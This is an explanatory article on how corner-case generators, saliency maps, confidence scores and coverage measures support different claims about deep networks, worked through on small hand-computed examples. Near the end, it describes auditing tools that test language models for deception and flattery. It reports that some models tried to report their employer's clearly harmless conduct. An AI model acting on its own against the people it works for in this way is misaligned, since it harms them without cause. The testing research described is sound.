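# What generated corner cases, saliency maps and confidence scores show about a deep network's decisions

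## Four kinds of claim about a network's behaviour

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program tunes the weights on examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers use such networks to recognise objects in photographs, control vehicles and produce text. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, so people who want to rely on one need other ways to examine its decisions.

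Researchers have built three kinds of tool for studying a network's decisions. Corner-case generators search for rare or unusual inputs on which a network behaves wrongly. A saliency map scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its influence on the output. A confidence score accompanies one prediction and should express how likely that prediction is to be right. The three tools support different claims about a network, and it is easy to mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

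### What a network computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each label it can assign. For a photograph, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, and the labels might be "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The label with the highest score is usually the prediction.

Layers of neurons lie between the input and the scores. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is on for an input if its output is above zero and off if it is zero. The input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and off.

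Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their method on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two layers of two neurons each, two scores, and no biases:

- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12)
- N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22
- y2 = −y1

The network assigns label 1 when y1 is the larger score and label 2 when y2 is. For the input (1, −2), the first neuron gives N11 = ReLU(1 + 2) = 3, and the second gives N12 = ReLU(1 − 2) = ReLU(−1) = 0. In the next layer, N21 = ReLU(0.5·3 − 0.2·0) = 1.5 and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·3 + 0.1·0) = ReLU(−1.5) = 0. The scores are therefore (1.5, −1.5), and the network predicts label 1.

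Most classifiers of this type have one more step, the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so label i receives e^(yi) / (e^(y1) + e^(y2)). For the scores (1.5, −1.5), the result is about 0.953 for label 1 and 0.047 for label 2. Although these numbers look like probabilities, 0.953 is not necessarily the chance that label 1 is correct, because the softmax only rescales the scores.

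Many saliency methods start from the input gradient, which lists how fast an output changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. At (1, −2) the neurons N12 and N22 are off, so y1 equals 0.5·(x1 − x2) and its gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 lifts y1 from 1.5 to 1.55, as the gradient predicts. If x1 rises to 3, the gradient predicts 2.5, but N12 switches on along the way and the true value is 2.3. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exact as long as the activation pattern stays the same, but it carries no information about what happens after a neuron switches.

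### What accuracy on a test set leaves open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples that were not in its training data. This accuracy is an average, so each situation counts only in proportion to its share of the test set. If a test set of 10,000 street images includes 50 of pedestrians at night, a network that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right scores 99.5%.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a well-known chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the common treatment, so the images without one are the clinically important ones. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that overall figures concealed performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important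 subsets. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) calls for measuring performance separately on each subset, by patient group and scanning equipment among other things. But someone has to think of the subset first, and the same recommendations describe finding the subsets at risk as a major challenge.

A good test score does not determine a network's behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

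Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore sample only a negligible fraction of them and may leave whole families of critical multiplications untried.

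Dijkstra's claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can try every input of a function that has finitely many, and tests do settle the matter for the inputs they cover. Trying every input is impractical for images, since a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take 2^6272 forms. Dijkstra's answer was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For a network, this means reasoning from its neurons and weights.

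### The four claims

A network fails only if it violates a specification, which is a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what the network must do on them. The running example has no real task, so we invent the specification that the network must assign label 1 whenever x1 is greater than x2.

An existence claim is a claim that the network fails on at least one input, so one example is enough to establish it. At (4, 3) the first layer gives N11 = 1 and N12 = 7. Then N21 = ReLU(0.5 − 1.4) = 0 and N22 = ReLU(−0.5 + 0.7) = 0.2, so the scores are (−0.2, 0.2) and the network assigns label 2, which is wrong because 4 is greater than 3. Corner-case generators search for inputs like this one.

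Saliency maps are used to make a different kind of claim, a single-case claim, about how the network produced its output on one particular input. For the input (1, −2), such a claim might be that the score of 1.5 came entirely through N11 and N21, and that a small increase in x1 would raise the score by half as much. A single-case claim can be true or false whether or not the prediction is correct.

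A frequency claim gives the rate of failures under a stated distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. If 99 inputs in 100 are (1, −2) and the other is (4, 3), the network in the running example breaks the rule 1% of the time. If the proportions are swapped, the same network breaks it 99% of the time. Confidence scores are meant as frequency claims, even though each score accompanies a single prediction. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so checking a score of 0.95 requires many predictions with that score, about 95% of which should be right.

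A universal claim covers every input in a stated set. Gopinath and colleagues write it as ∀X: σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X)), where F is the network, σ describes the set and P states what must hold of the output. In the running example, one such claim is that every input with x1 > x2 and x2 ≤ 0 receives label 1. Because x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 is at most x1 − x2, so N12 is at most N11. Then N21 is at least 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N11 = 0.3·N11, which is positive because x1 > x2. The sum that feeds N22 is at most −0.4·N11, so N22 is off. Hence y1 is positive and y2 is negative. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Similar reasoning, case by case, yields the complete map of the network's decisions.

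Formal verification can establish a universal claim, which none of the three tools can do. It means proving mathematically that a specification holds for every input the specification names, or finding a counterexample. A proof may be infeasible for large networks, and Gopinath and colleagues suggest that in such cases one show only that P holds with at least a certain probability among inputs that satisfy σ, which is a frequency claim.

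### Why one claim does not yield another

If a tester draws a thousand random inputs from the region where x1 > x2 and x2 ≤ 0, the proof above shows that all of them will pass. The failure rate under that distribution is exactly zero. Yet the rule "label 1 whenever x1 > x2" is false, since (4, 3) is a counterexample. Passing tests can bound the failure rate under the distribution they were drawn from, but they cannot prove a claim about inputs that distribution never produces.

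Conversely, we cannot tell from the failure at (4, 3) how often users will meet such an input, because that depends on where the inputs come from. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n failing inputs gives a tester only a lower bound on how many exist, while a security guarantee requires an upper bound.

A single-case claim may not show whether a network follows a rule on every input. If we set the weights 0.2 and 0.1 in the running example to zero, N12 no longer affects anything, y1 equals 0.5·N11 for every input, and the altered network assigns label 1 whenever x1 > x2. The original network breaks this rule at (4, 3). But at (1, −2), where N12 is off, the two networks have the same neuron values, scores, softmax output and gradient. An explanation that uses only those quantities at (1, −2) must therefore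 be the same for both networks, so even an accurate one cannot show which network obeys the rule.

A universal claim that every input in a set passes also implies that the set contains no failing input and that the failure frequency is zero under any distribution confined to the set. These conclusions don't cover inputs outside the set, so the claim's usefulness depends heavily on whether anyone can specify the set that matters.

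### Classes of situations

In practice, people care about classes of situations, which are sets of inputs they would describe together, such as "all night-time images with a pedestrian". A verifier can prove something about a class only if the class is defined mathematically.

For some control networks, the class of situations is easy to specify. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its network versions take a few meaningful quantities as input. One property that Gopinath and colleagues checked defines the class by five intervals, one each for the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It requires the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout those intervals.

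Individual pixels have no such meaning. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) note in *CAMUS* that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. A program that could pick out the images with pedestrians and locate the pedestrians without error would already have solved the network's perception problem.

"Pedestrian" is hard to define. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head", suitably connected and standing. That fits many pedestrians but excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a parked van. "Less than eight feet tall" includes almost everyone, but also dogs and litter bins. Formal logic does not help by itself, because a formula that uses "leg", "torso" and "head" needs each term defined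 in pixels, which is as hard as defining "pedestrian". The paper calls this the grounding problem.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) say in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that specifications for learned components are hard to write, and perhaps impossible for some tasks. They propose specifying the whole system instead, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement is sensible for the car, but it doesn't specify what the car's recognition network must do on a particular image.

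Researchers who want to make a claim about the network itself have replaced the class of situations with something they can define precisely. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that much of this work checks properties that don't require describing a set of images, such as whether the label stays constant under small changes to one given image. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that this leaves a gap, because nobody can list all the natural images around which to run the check.

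Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator whose settings include the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. A specification can then require the right output on every image the simulator can produce. This defines the set of images exactly, but the pedestrians are simulated, and the specification doesn't establish how well they represent real ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise objects such as stop signs, and writes the specification in terms of that network's output. The proof doesn't cover stop signs that the second network misses.

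## How programs search for inputs that make a network fail

Random testing rarely triggers a failure that depends on an unusual combination of conditions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that mistakes a face for a car when the nose is red. Testers will miss this error unless the test set includes a face with a red nose. Corner-case generators search for such inputs deliberately.

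A program that searches for failures needs a search guide, a quantity it can compute for each input to choose what to try next. It also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is wrong. Human labels are the usual oracle, but a program that creates thousands of new inputs has no labels for them. The tools below differ largely in what they use instead of labels.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore compares several networks that perform the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image to find that out. Software engineers call this differential testing and used it on compilers and PDF viewers before anyone applied it to neural networks.

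The search starts from a seed, an unlabelled input to which all the networks assign the same label, c. The program picks one network at random and tries to change the input so that this network abandons c while the others keep it. To do so, it increases the following sum:

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 · (the chosen network's score for c) + λ2 · (the output of an inactive neuron)

The first two terms favour inputs on which the networks' outputs differ. The third favours inputs that activate a neuron that no earlier test has switched on, which steers the search towards untested parts of the networks. The tester sets λ1 and λ2 to balance these aims.

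DeepXplore increases the sum by gradient ascent. It computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in that direction, and repeats. Training a network also uses gradients, but it changes the weights, which DeepXplore keeps fixed. When the chosen network disagrees with the others, DeepXplore saves the input and moves on to another seed.

Without further limits, this procedure could produce images that no camera would take. DeepXplore therefore modifies the gradient before each step. The lighting constraint makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. One occlusion constraint lets only the pixels inside a single small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the lens. Another lets several tiny patches become darker, to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists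 an app's permissions and components, but not delete any, so that the app keeps working.

### A search by hand

Two linear scorers, A = 2·x1 − x2 and B = x1 − 2·x2, can illustrate the procedure. Each assigns label 1 if its score is positive and label 2 if it is negative. Neither has hidden neurons, so the third term disappears. With λ1 = 1, the program has to increase A − B, which equals x1 + x2. The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so a step size of 0.6 adds 0.6 to both x1 and x2.

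| Point | A | B | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (2, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.0 | both assign 1 |
| After one step (2.6, 1.1) | 4.1 | 0.4 | both assign 1 |
| After two steps (3.2, 1.7) | 4.7 | −0.2 | A assigns 1, B assigns 2 |

Because each step changes both inputs equally, this search would also satisfy the lighting constraint.

The scorers now disagree, but the method doesn't show which one is right. The rule from the previous section assigns label 1 whenever x1 is greater than x2, so B is wrong. If the rule instead assigned label 1 only when x1 is more than twice x2, A would be wrong, even though the search would have taken the same steps.

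### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks, which run the same lines of code on almost every input. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in each network that Pei and colleagues tested.

DeepXplore proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, sets of ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

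In the running example, with a threshold of zero, the input (1, −2) activates N11 and N21, so its neuron coverage is 50%. The input (4, 3) activates N11, N12 and N22, for 75% coverage. Together, the two inputs activate all four neurons, for 100% coverage.

The formula in the paper instead counts a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold "for all" test inputs. Only N11 meets that condition here, so the two inputs would score 25%, and adding tests could never raise the score. Pei and colleagues' description of their experiments makes clear that they mean at least one input, and Odena and Goodfellow (2018) restate the definition that way in *TensorFuzz*. Researchers disagree about whether high neuron coverage predicts anything useful.

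### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, and started each run from 2,000 randomly chosen seeds. The program took about a second per generated input on a laptop.

| Dataset | Differences found, by network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Driving video (Udacity) | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
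| PDF files, harmful or harmless | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps, harmful or harmless | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

In the best-known case, a driving network correctly steers left when given a photograph of a road, but steers right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same photograph. Anyone who looks at the two pictures can tell that the second decision is wrong.

The counts measure disagreement, and a large count can consist of many versions of one mistake. Pei and colleagues point out that a tester can produce any number of such images by making tiny changes to one of them. The neuron term is meant to prevent this. In one run on handwritten digits, switching it on reduced the number of differences from 871 to 776 but raised the average pixel distance between the generated images and their seeds from 237.9 to 283.3. Pei and colleagues take the larger distance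 as a gain in diversity, but this evidence is indirect, since images can lie far from their seeds and still expose the same fault.

Differential testing also needs networks that differ enough, because it cannot find a mistake that all of them make. When the researchers trained two copies of a small digit classifier on data that differed by a single example, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed an average of 616 steps when 100 examples differed, and 257 when 10,000 did.

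The generated inputs can serve as training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 of them to the training sets of three digit classifiers and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. The networks labelled the new images by majority vote, without human help, so the method depends on the majority usually being right.

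In another experiment, the researchers trained one digit classifier on clean data and a second on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then searched for the training images that most resembled them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. In this case the researchers could tell which network was wrong when the two disagreed, because they knew in advance which data were clean.

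### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network change its label, though the alteration is too small for a person to notice. The search usually follows the gradient of the network's own score, so it needs only one network. The original input's label serves as the oracle, on the assumption that an invisible change cannot alter the right answer.

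The network in the running example also has adversarial examples if we allow somewhat larger changes. At (3, 1), the first layer gives N11 = 2 and N12 = 4, and the second gives N21 = 0.2 and N22 = 0. The network assigns label 1, which is correct under the rule. The gradient of y1 at this point is (0.3, −0.7), so lowering x1 and raising x2 both reduce y1. Lowering x1 and raising x2 by 0.7 each gives (2.3, 1.7), where N11 = 0.6 and N12 is still 4, so N21 = 0 and N22 = ReLU(−0.3 + 0.4) = 0.1. The network now assigns label 2, which is wrong because 2.3 is greater than 1.7.

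If we change each input by 1.2 instead, we get (1.8, 2.2), and the network again assigns label 2. But x1 is no longer greater than x2, so the rule no longer requires label 1, and we can't use the original label to check the network's answer.

Adversarial searches keep to small changes because visible changes would require a person to check each image. Pei and colleagues regard this restriction as a serious weakness, since it excludes changes such as different lighting. In their experiments, DeepXplore's inputs also activated 33.2% more neurons on average than the same number of adversarial inputs.

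### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic relation describes how a program's output should change when its input changes in a particular way. For example, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a tester can check a program that computes sines by running it on a number and its negative, without knowing the correct value for either. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form as p(f(i)) = g(p(i)) for every input i, where p is the program, f changes the input and g makes the corresponding change to the output.

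*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to networks that steer cars. Rain, fog, blur or a slight rotation of the camera should hardly affect the steering angle. DeepTest adds such effects to road photographs and uses neuron coverage to guide the search, giving priority to effects that have already activated new neurons.

Requiring exactly the same angle would flag harmless variations, so the researchers allow some tolerance. An output passes if

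(human angle for the original image − network's angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ · (the network's mean squared error on the original images)

The λ in this formula is a tolerance, unrelated to the weights in DeepXplore. The human steering angle comes from the original photograph's label, so the method needs labelled seeds but no labels for the new images.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed well in a public self-driving competition. With λ = 5 they reported 6,339 errors, of which they judged 130 to be false alarms after looking at the images. The total depends heavily on the tolerance. For images with added rain, DeepTest flagged 6,133 outputs at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and only 63 at λ = 10. Fog accounted for 4,448 of the errors at λ = 5, and 4,112 of those came from one network. (The paper's running text swaps the rain and fog totals, but its tables agree with each other.)

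For simple changes such as rotation, the researchers also filtered the results further, counting errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter is meant to remove cases in which the change alters the right answer, as rotating an image by 30 degrees may. However, it also removes settings at which the network does badly overall, which a tester would particularly want to know about.

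Testing a valid relation can still miss an error. The running example has no biases, so doubling both inputs doubles every neuron's output and leaves the network's label unchanged. Doubling also doesn't change whether x1 is greater than x2, so the correct label stays the same. The network therefore satisfies the relation on every input. But it wrongly assigns label 2 to both (4, 3) and (8, 6), and no test of the relation would expose this error.

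### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input for further changes if that input made the program do something new. For ordinary software, "new" means running code that no earlier input ran, but a fuzzer for neural networks needs a different definition.

Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage but found it too easy to satisfy with a few inputs. Their tool records the outputs of selected neurons as a list of numbers, and treats an input as new if its list is more than a set distance from every list seen so far. The user writes the condition that serves as the oracle.

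In one experiment, the fuzzer searched for images that made a network output "not a number", the marker that computers return for invalid arithmetic such as zero divided by zero. No image should produce this output, so it is an indisputable sign of an error. The researchers deliberately built a digit classifier with unsafe arithmetic. It reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault. The fuzzer found the fault in all ten runs, while random search never found it in ten attempts of 100,000 samples each.

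In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a 16-bit copy, which developers often make to save memory. Although the two agreed on all 10,000 test images, the fuzzer found nearby images on which they disagreed for 70% of the images it started from. It could change each pixel by at most 0.4 in the units of the network's input. Random search found no disagreements with the same number of changes.

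*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) replaces random noise with changes that resemble ordinary differences between photographs. Four of these affect pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). The oracle is the assumption that the changed picture still shows the same thing. This becomes doubtful as changes accumulate, so DeepHunter applies at most one change that moves pixels to each image. It also lets pixel values change by any amount if only a few pixels are affected, but by a limited amount if many are. The tester can choose among six coverage measures to guide the search.

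Later fuzzers mostly change the search method. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes DeepSmartFuzzer, which looks for promising sequences of changes using tree search, as game-playing programs do, and DeepEvolution, which evolves a population of candidates. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a more recent fuzzer.

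### Searching for the boundary of correct behaviour

A failing input may be too strange to matter. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore look for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it does not. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. In the search by hand above, (2.6, 1.1) and (3.2, 1.7) form such a pair for scorer B under the rule that x1 > x2 requires label 1.

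DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as a few smooth curves and a road as a line through a few control points. It moves the points instead of editing pixels, then draws the digit or builds the road in a driving simulator. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate pairs, alters them at random and keeps the best for the next round. One measure favours pairs whose members resemble each other but differ from the pairs already found, and a second favours pairs close to the frontier, where the network starts to fail. The network's output counts as correct if it matches the original image's label or, in the driving task, if the simulated car keeps to its lane.

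The frontier's position is then evidence of the network's quality. A well-trained lane-keeping network failed almost only on roads that violate American guidelines for highway design, whereas a poorly trained one also failed on many acceptable roads. For digits, Riccio and Tonella asked 20 people recruited online to judge the images at the frontier. The comparison therefore also requires a judgement about which inputs the network should be able to handle, which the search algorithm cannot supply. DLFuzz, an earlier tool that edits pixels, produced less realistic and less varied images.

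### Image generators

Gradient methods are poorly suited to simulating weather, because it is difficult to compute how an image's pixels should change as snow falls. The shorter 2019 version of *DeepXplore* suggests using image generators for this. One type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of a network that produces images and a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. *DeepRoad* combines a GAN with metamorphic testing of driving networks.

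More recent work uses diffusion models, which create or edit an image by removing noise step by step, often following a written description. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, use them to edit a driving simulator's images to show conditions that the simulator doesn't offer. An automatic check rejects images if the editing has changed the content of the scene. The simulator still tracks the car, so its record can serve as the oracle, as long as the road in the edited images is in the same place as the simulated one.

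### Language models

Odena and Goodfellow also tried their fuzzer on a small language model that wrote text in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. The fuzzer added, deleted or replaced characters in the opening text, using the network's internal state to guide its search. The model failed if it produced any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours the fuzzer made it produce six of them, while random search found one.

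A word list is a precise oracle, but it cannot detect whether a chatbot has deceived someone, because that depends on the meaning of the whole conversation. Developers now assign much of this work to other language models. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, such as an email program. The auditor chooses each message based on the previous replies, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. The method doesn't need gradients or neuron outputs, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

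In Petri, the oracle is a third model, called the judge. It reads the finished conversation and scores it against written descriptions of behaviours such as deception and flattery. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 situations on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer's conduct even when it was clearly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Unlike a disagreement in DeepXplore, the judge's score identifies which model misbehaved, but the tester has to rely on that score or read the conversation.

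Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, starts from a description of a single behaviour. Language models write many scenarios that might provoke it, hold the conversations and score them. Bloom then reports how often the behaviour appeared in those scenarios, which is not a measure of how often it appears in conversations with real users. To test the scoring, Anthropic compared several judge models with human scores on 40 conversations. The best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the conversations in the same order as people did. Even a perfect rank correlation would not show whether the judge and the human readers used the same threshold for unacceptable behaviour.

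## What a collection of generated failures shows

Each valid failure from a corner-case generator proves that the network goes wrong on at least one input. A tester who finds thousands of failures may also want to conclude that the search was thorough and few faults remain. High neuron coverage can seem to support this, because it means that the tests have activated most of the network.

In the running example, two tests are enough for 100% neuron coverage. The input (1, −2) activates N11 and N21. The input (0, 1) activates the other two neurons, N12 and N22, since N11 = ReLU(−1) = 0 and N12 = 1, which give N21 = ReLU(−0.2) = 0 and N22 = 0.1. The network passes both tests. It assigns label 1 to (1, −2), as the rule requires, and label 2 to (0, 1), where the rule does not apply because x1 is smaller than x2.

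These tests reveal none of the network's faults. At (−1, 0), both sums in the first layer are negative, so every neuron is off, the scores tie at (0, 0), and the network assigns no label. The rule does not cover this input, but a developer would probably not want a classifier that gives no answer. At (6.5, 3.5), N11 = 3 and N12 = 10, but N21 = ReLU(1.5 − 2) = 0 and N22 = ReLU(−1.5 + 1) = 0, so the scores tie again. Here x1 is greater than x2, so the tie violates the rule. The tests also miss the wrong label at (4, 3).

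Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, but the output depends on which neurons are on together. Four neurons could form 2^4 = 16 activation patterns. Only six can occur in this network, partly because N21 and N22 are never on at the same time. The two tests produce two of those six. A tester could easily try one input for each possible pattern in this network, but one of the digit classifiers DeepXplore tested has 268 neurons, which could form up to 2^268 patterns, or nearly 5 × 10^80.

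### Does neuron coverage predict anything useful?

Pei and colleagues argue that different neurons tend to detect different features, so tests that activate more neurons should exercise more of what a network has learned. They compared pairs of digits on the 268-neuron classifier, where each digit activated about 84 neurons. Two digits with the same label shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two digits with different labels. Neuron coverage therefore responds to variety among the labels.

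Their main evidence comes from three runs of DeepXplore, each done first without and then with the term that rewards activating new neurons. Each arrow in the table points from the result without the term to the result with it.

| Run | Disagreements found | Average distance from seed | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% |
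| 3 | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in neuron coverage can make the tests much more diverse. Across the three runs, however, distance rose less when coverage rose more. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they provide no evidence that neuron coverage measures how diverse the tests are.

In one case from the same experiments, full neuron coverage left many problems to find. The ordinary test set of PDF files reached 100% coverage, but the three networks still mislabelled almost 4% of its files, and DeepXplore found many disagreements between the networks when it started from files in that set.

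In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage is a useful guide when searching for failures. They added a term to adversarial searches that rewards activating more neurons, then compared the resulting collections of tests. Collections with higher neuron coverage exposed fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and led to predictions that favoured some labels over others. This is evidence against maximising neuron coverage during a search, though it doesn't settle whether neuron coverage tells us anything useful about a collection of ordinary photographs.

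Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied robustness, a network's ability to keep its output stable under small changes to the input. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial examples, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks in all. For each network they calculated eight coverage measures, two robustness measures and fifteen measures of how well attacks and defences worked. They found only limited rank correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness. A coverage measure that correlates poorly with robustness could still help testers find faults, since robustness concerns only small changes to an input.

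In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) checked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage revealed more faults. Because many wrong predictions can have the same cause, they grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. For each of five networks, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

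On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between coverage and faults ranged from −7% to 29%. It was statistically significant for sets of 400 and 1,000 images but not for smaller sets. On three of the other networks, it was not significant at any size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated, which is somewhat stronger than their data allow. The results make a strong correlation unlikely but don't rule out a weak one, because a study with 60 test sets would miss a true correlation of 20% about two times in three.

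Earlier studies were more favourable to coverage measures because researchers had mostly validated the measures on adversarial examples. Studies that found a positive correlation with such inputs found no significant correlation with natural images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't use the tested network. A separate image-recognition network turns each image into a list of feature values, which can be treated as an arrow in space. The measure is the squared volume that the arrows span. Similar images give arrows that point in similar directions, so they span little volume. On the same four networks, this measure had correlations of 25% to 39% with the number of faults. It does better than neuron coverage, but these correlations account for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank.

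### Measuring the spread of neuron outputs

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) attributes the poor results to two features of neuron coverage. It reduces each neuron's output to on or off, and it doesn't account for how neurons in a layer tend to vary together. The paper's replacement, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely each layer's outputs spread over the test inputs.

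NLC uses the variances and covariances of neurons' outputs. A neuron's variance is the average squared difference between its outputs and their mean. To get the covariance of two neurons, we multiply their outputs' differences from their means for each input and average the products. The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m variances and covariances and divides by m². The network's score is the sum over its layers.

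For the tests (1, −2) and (0, 1), the first layer of the running example outputs (3, 0) and (0, 1). The variances are 2.25 and 0.25 and the covariance is −0.75, so the layer's score is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 1. The second layer's score, calculated the same way, is 0.16, for a total of 1.16.

To compare NLC with earlier measures, Yuan and colleagues needed test sets with a known order of quality. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they used the 17,500 real reviews in the test set and two sets of imitations, made by repeatedly shuffling the words of 100 sentences. They assumed that a good measure should rank the real reviews first. The table shows how much coverage each set added to that of the training data.

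| Test set | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.5) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 0.015% | 1,279.81 |
| Shuffled sentences, ten times as many | 0.027% | 132.99 |
| Shuffled sentences, same number | 0.018% | 11.01 |

Neuron coverage ranks both sets of scrambled text above the real reviews, while NLC gives the expected order.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. For example, adding a test should never lower the score, but it can lower NLC. In the running example, (0.4, 0.3) produces the same wrong label as (4, 3). Adding it to the two tests above lowers the score from 1.16 to 0.94, even though it is the only one of the three that reveals a failure.

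Yuan and colleagues knew that the score could fall, so they update it only when a new input raises it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose outputs on four tests are 10, −10, 5 and −5. In that order, the first two tests give a variance of 100 and the rule discards the other two. If 5 and −5 come first, the rule keeps all four tests and the variance is 62.5. Kim and colleagues also shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on the larger ImageNet set.

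NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't tell from a score of 1.16 how much remains to be done. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

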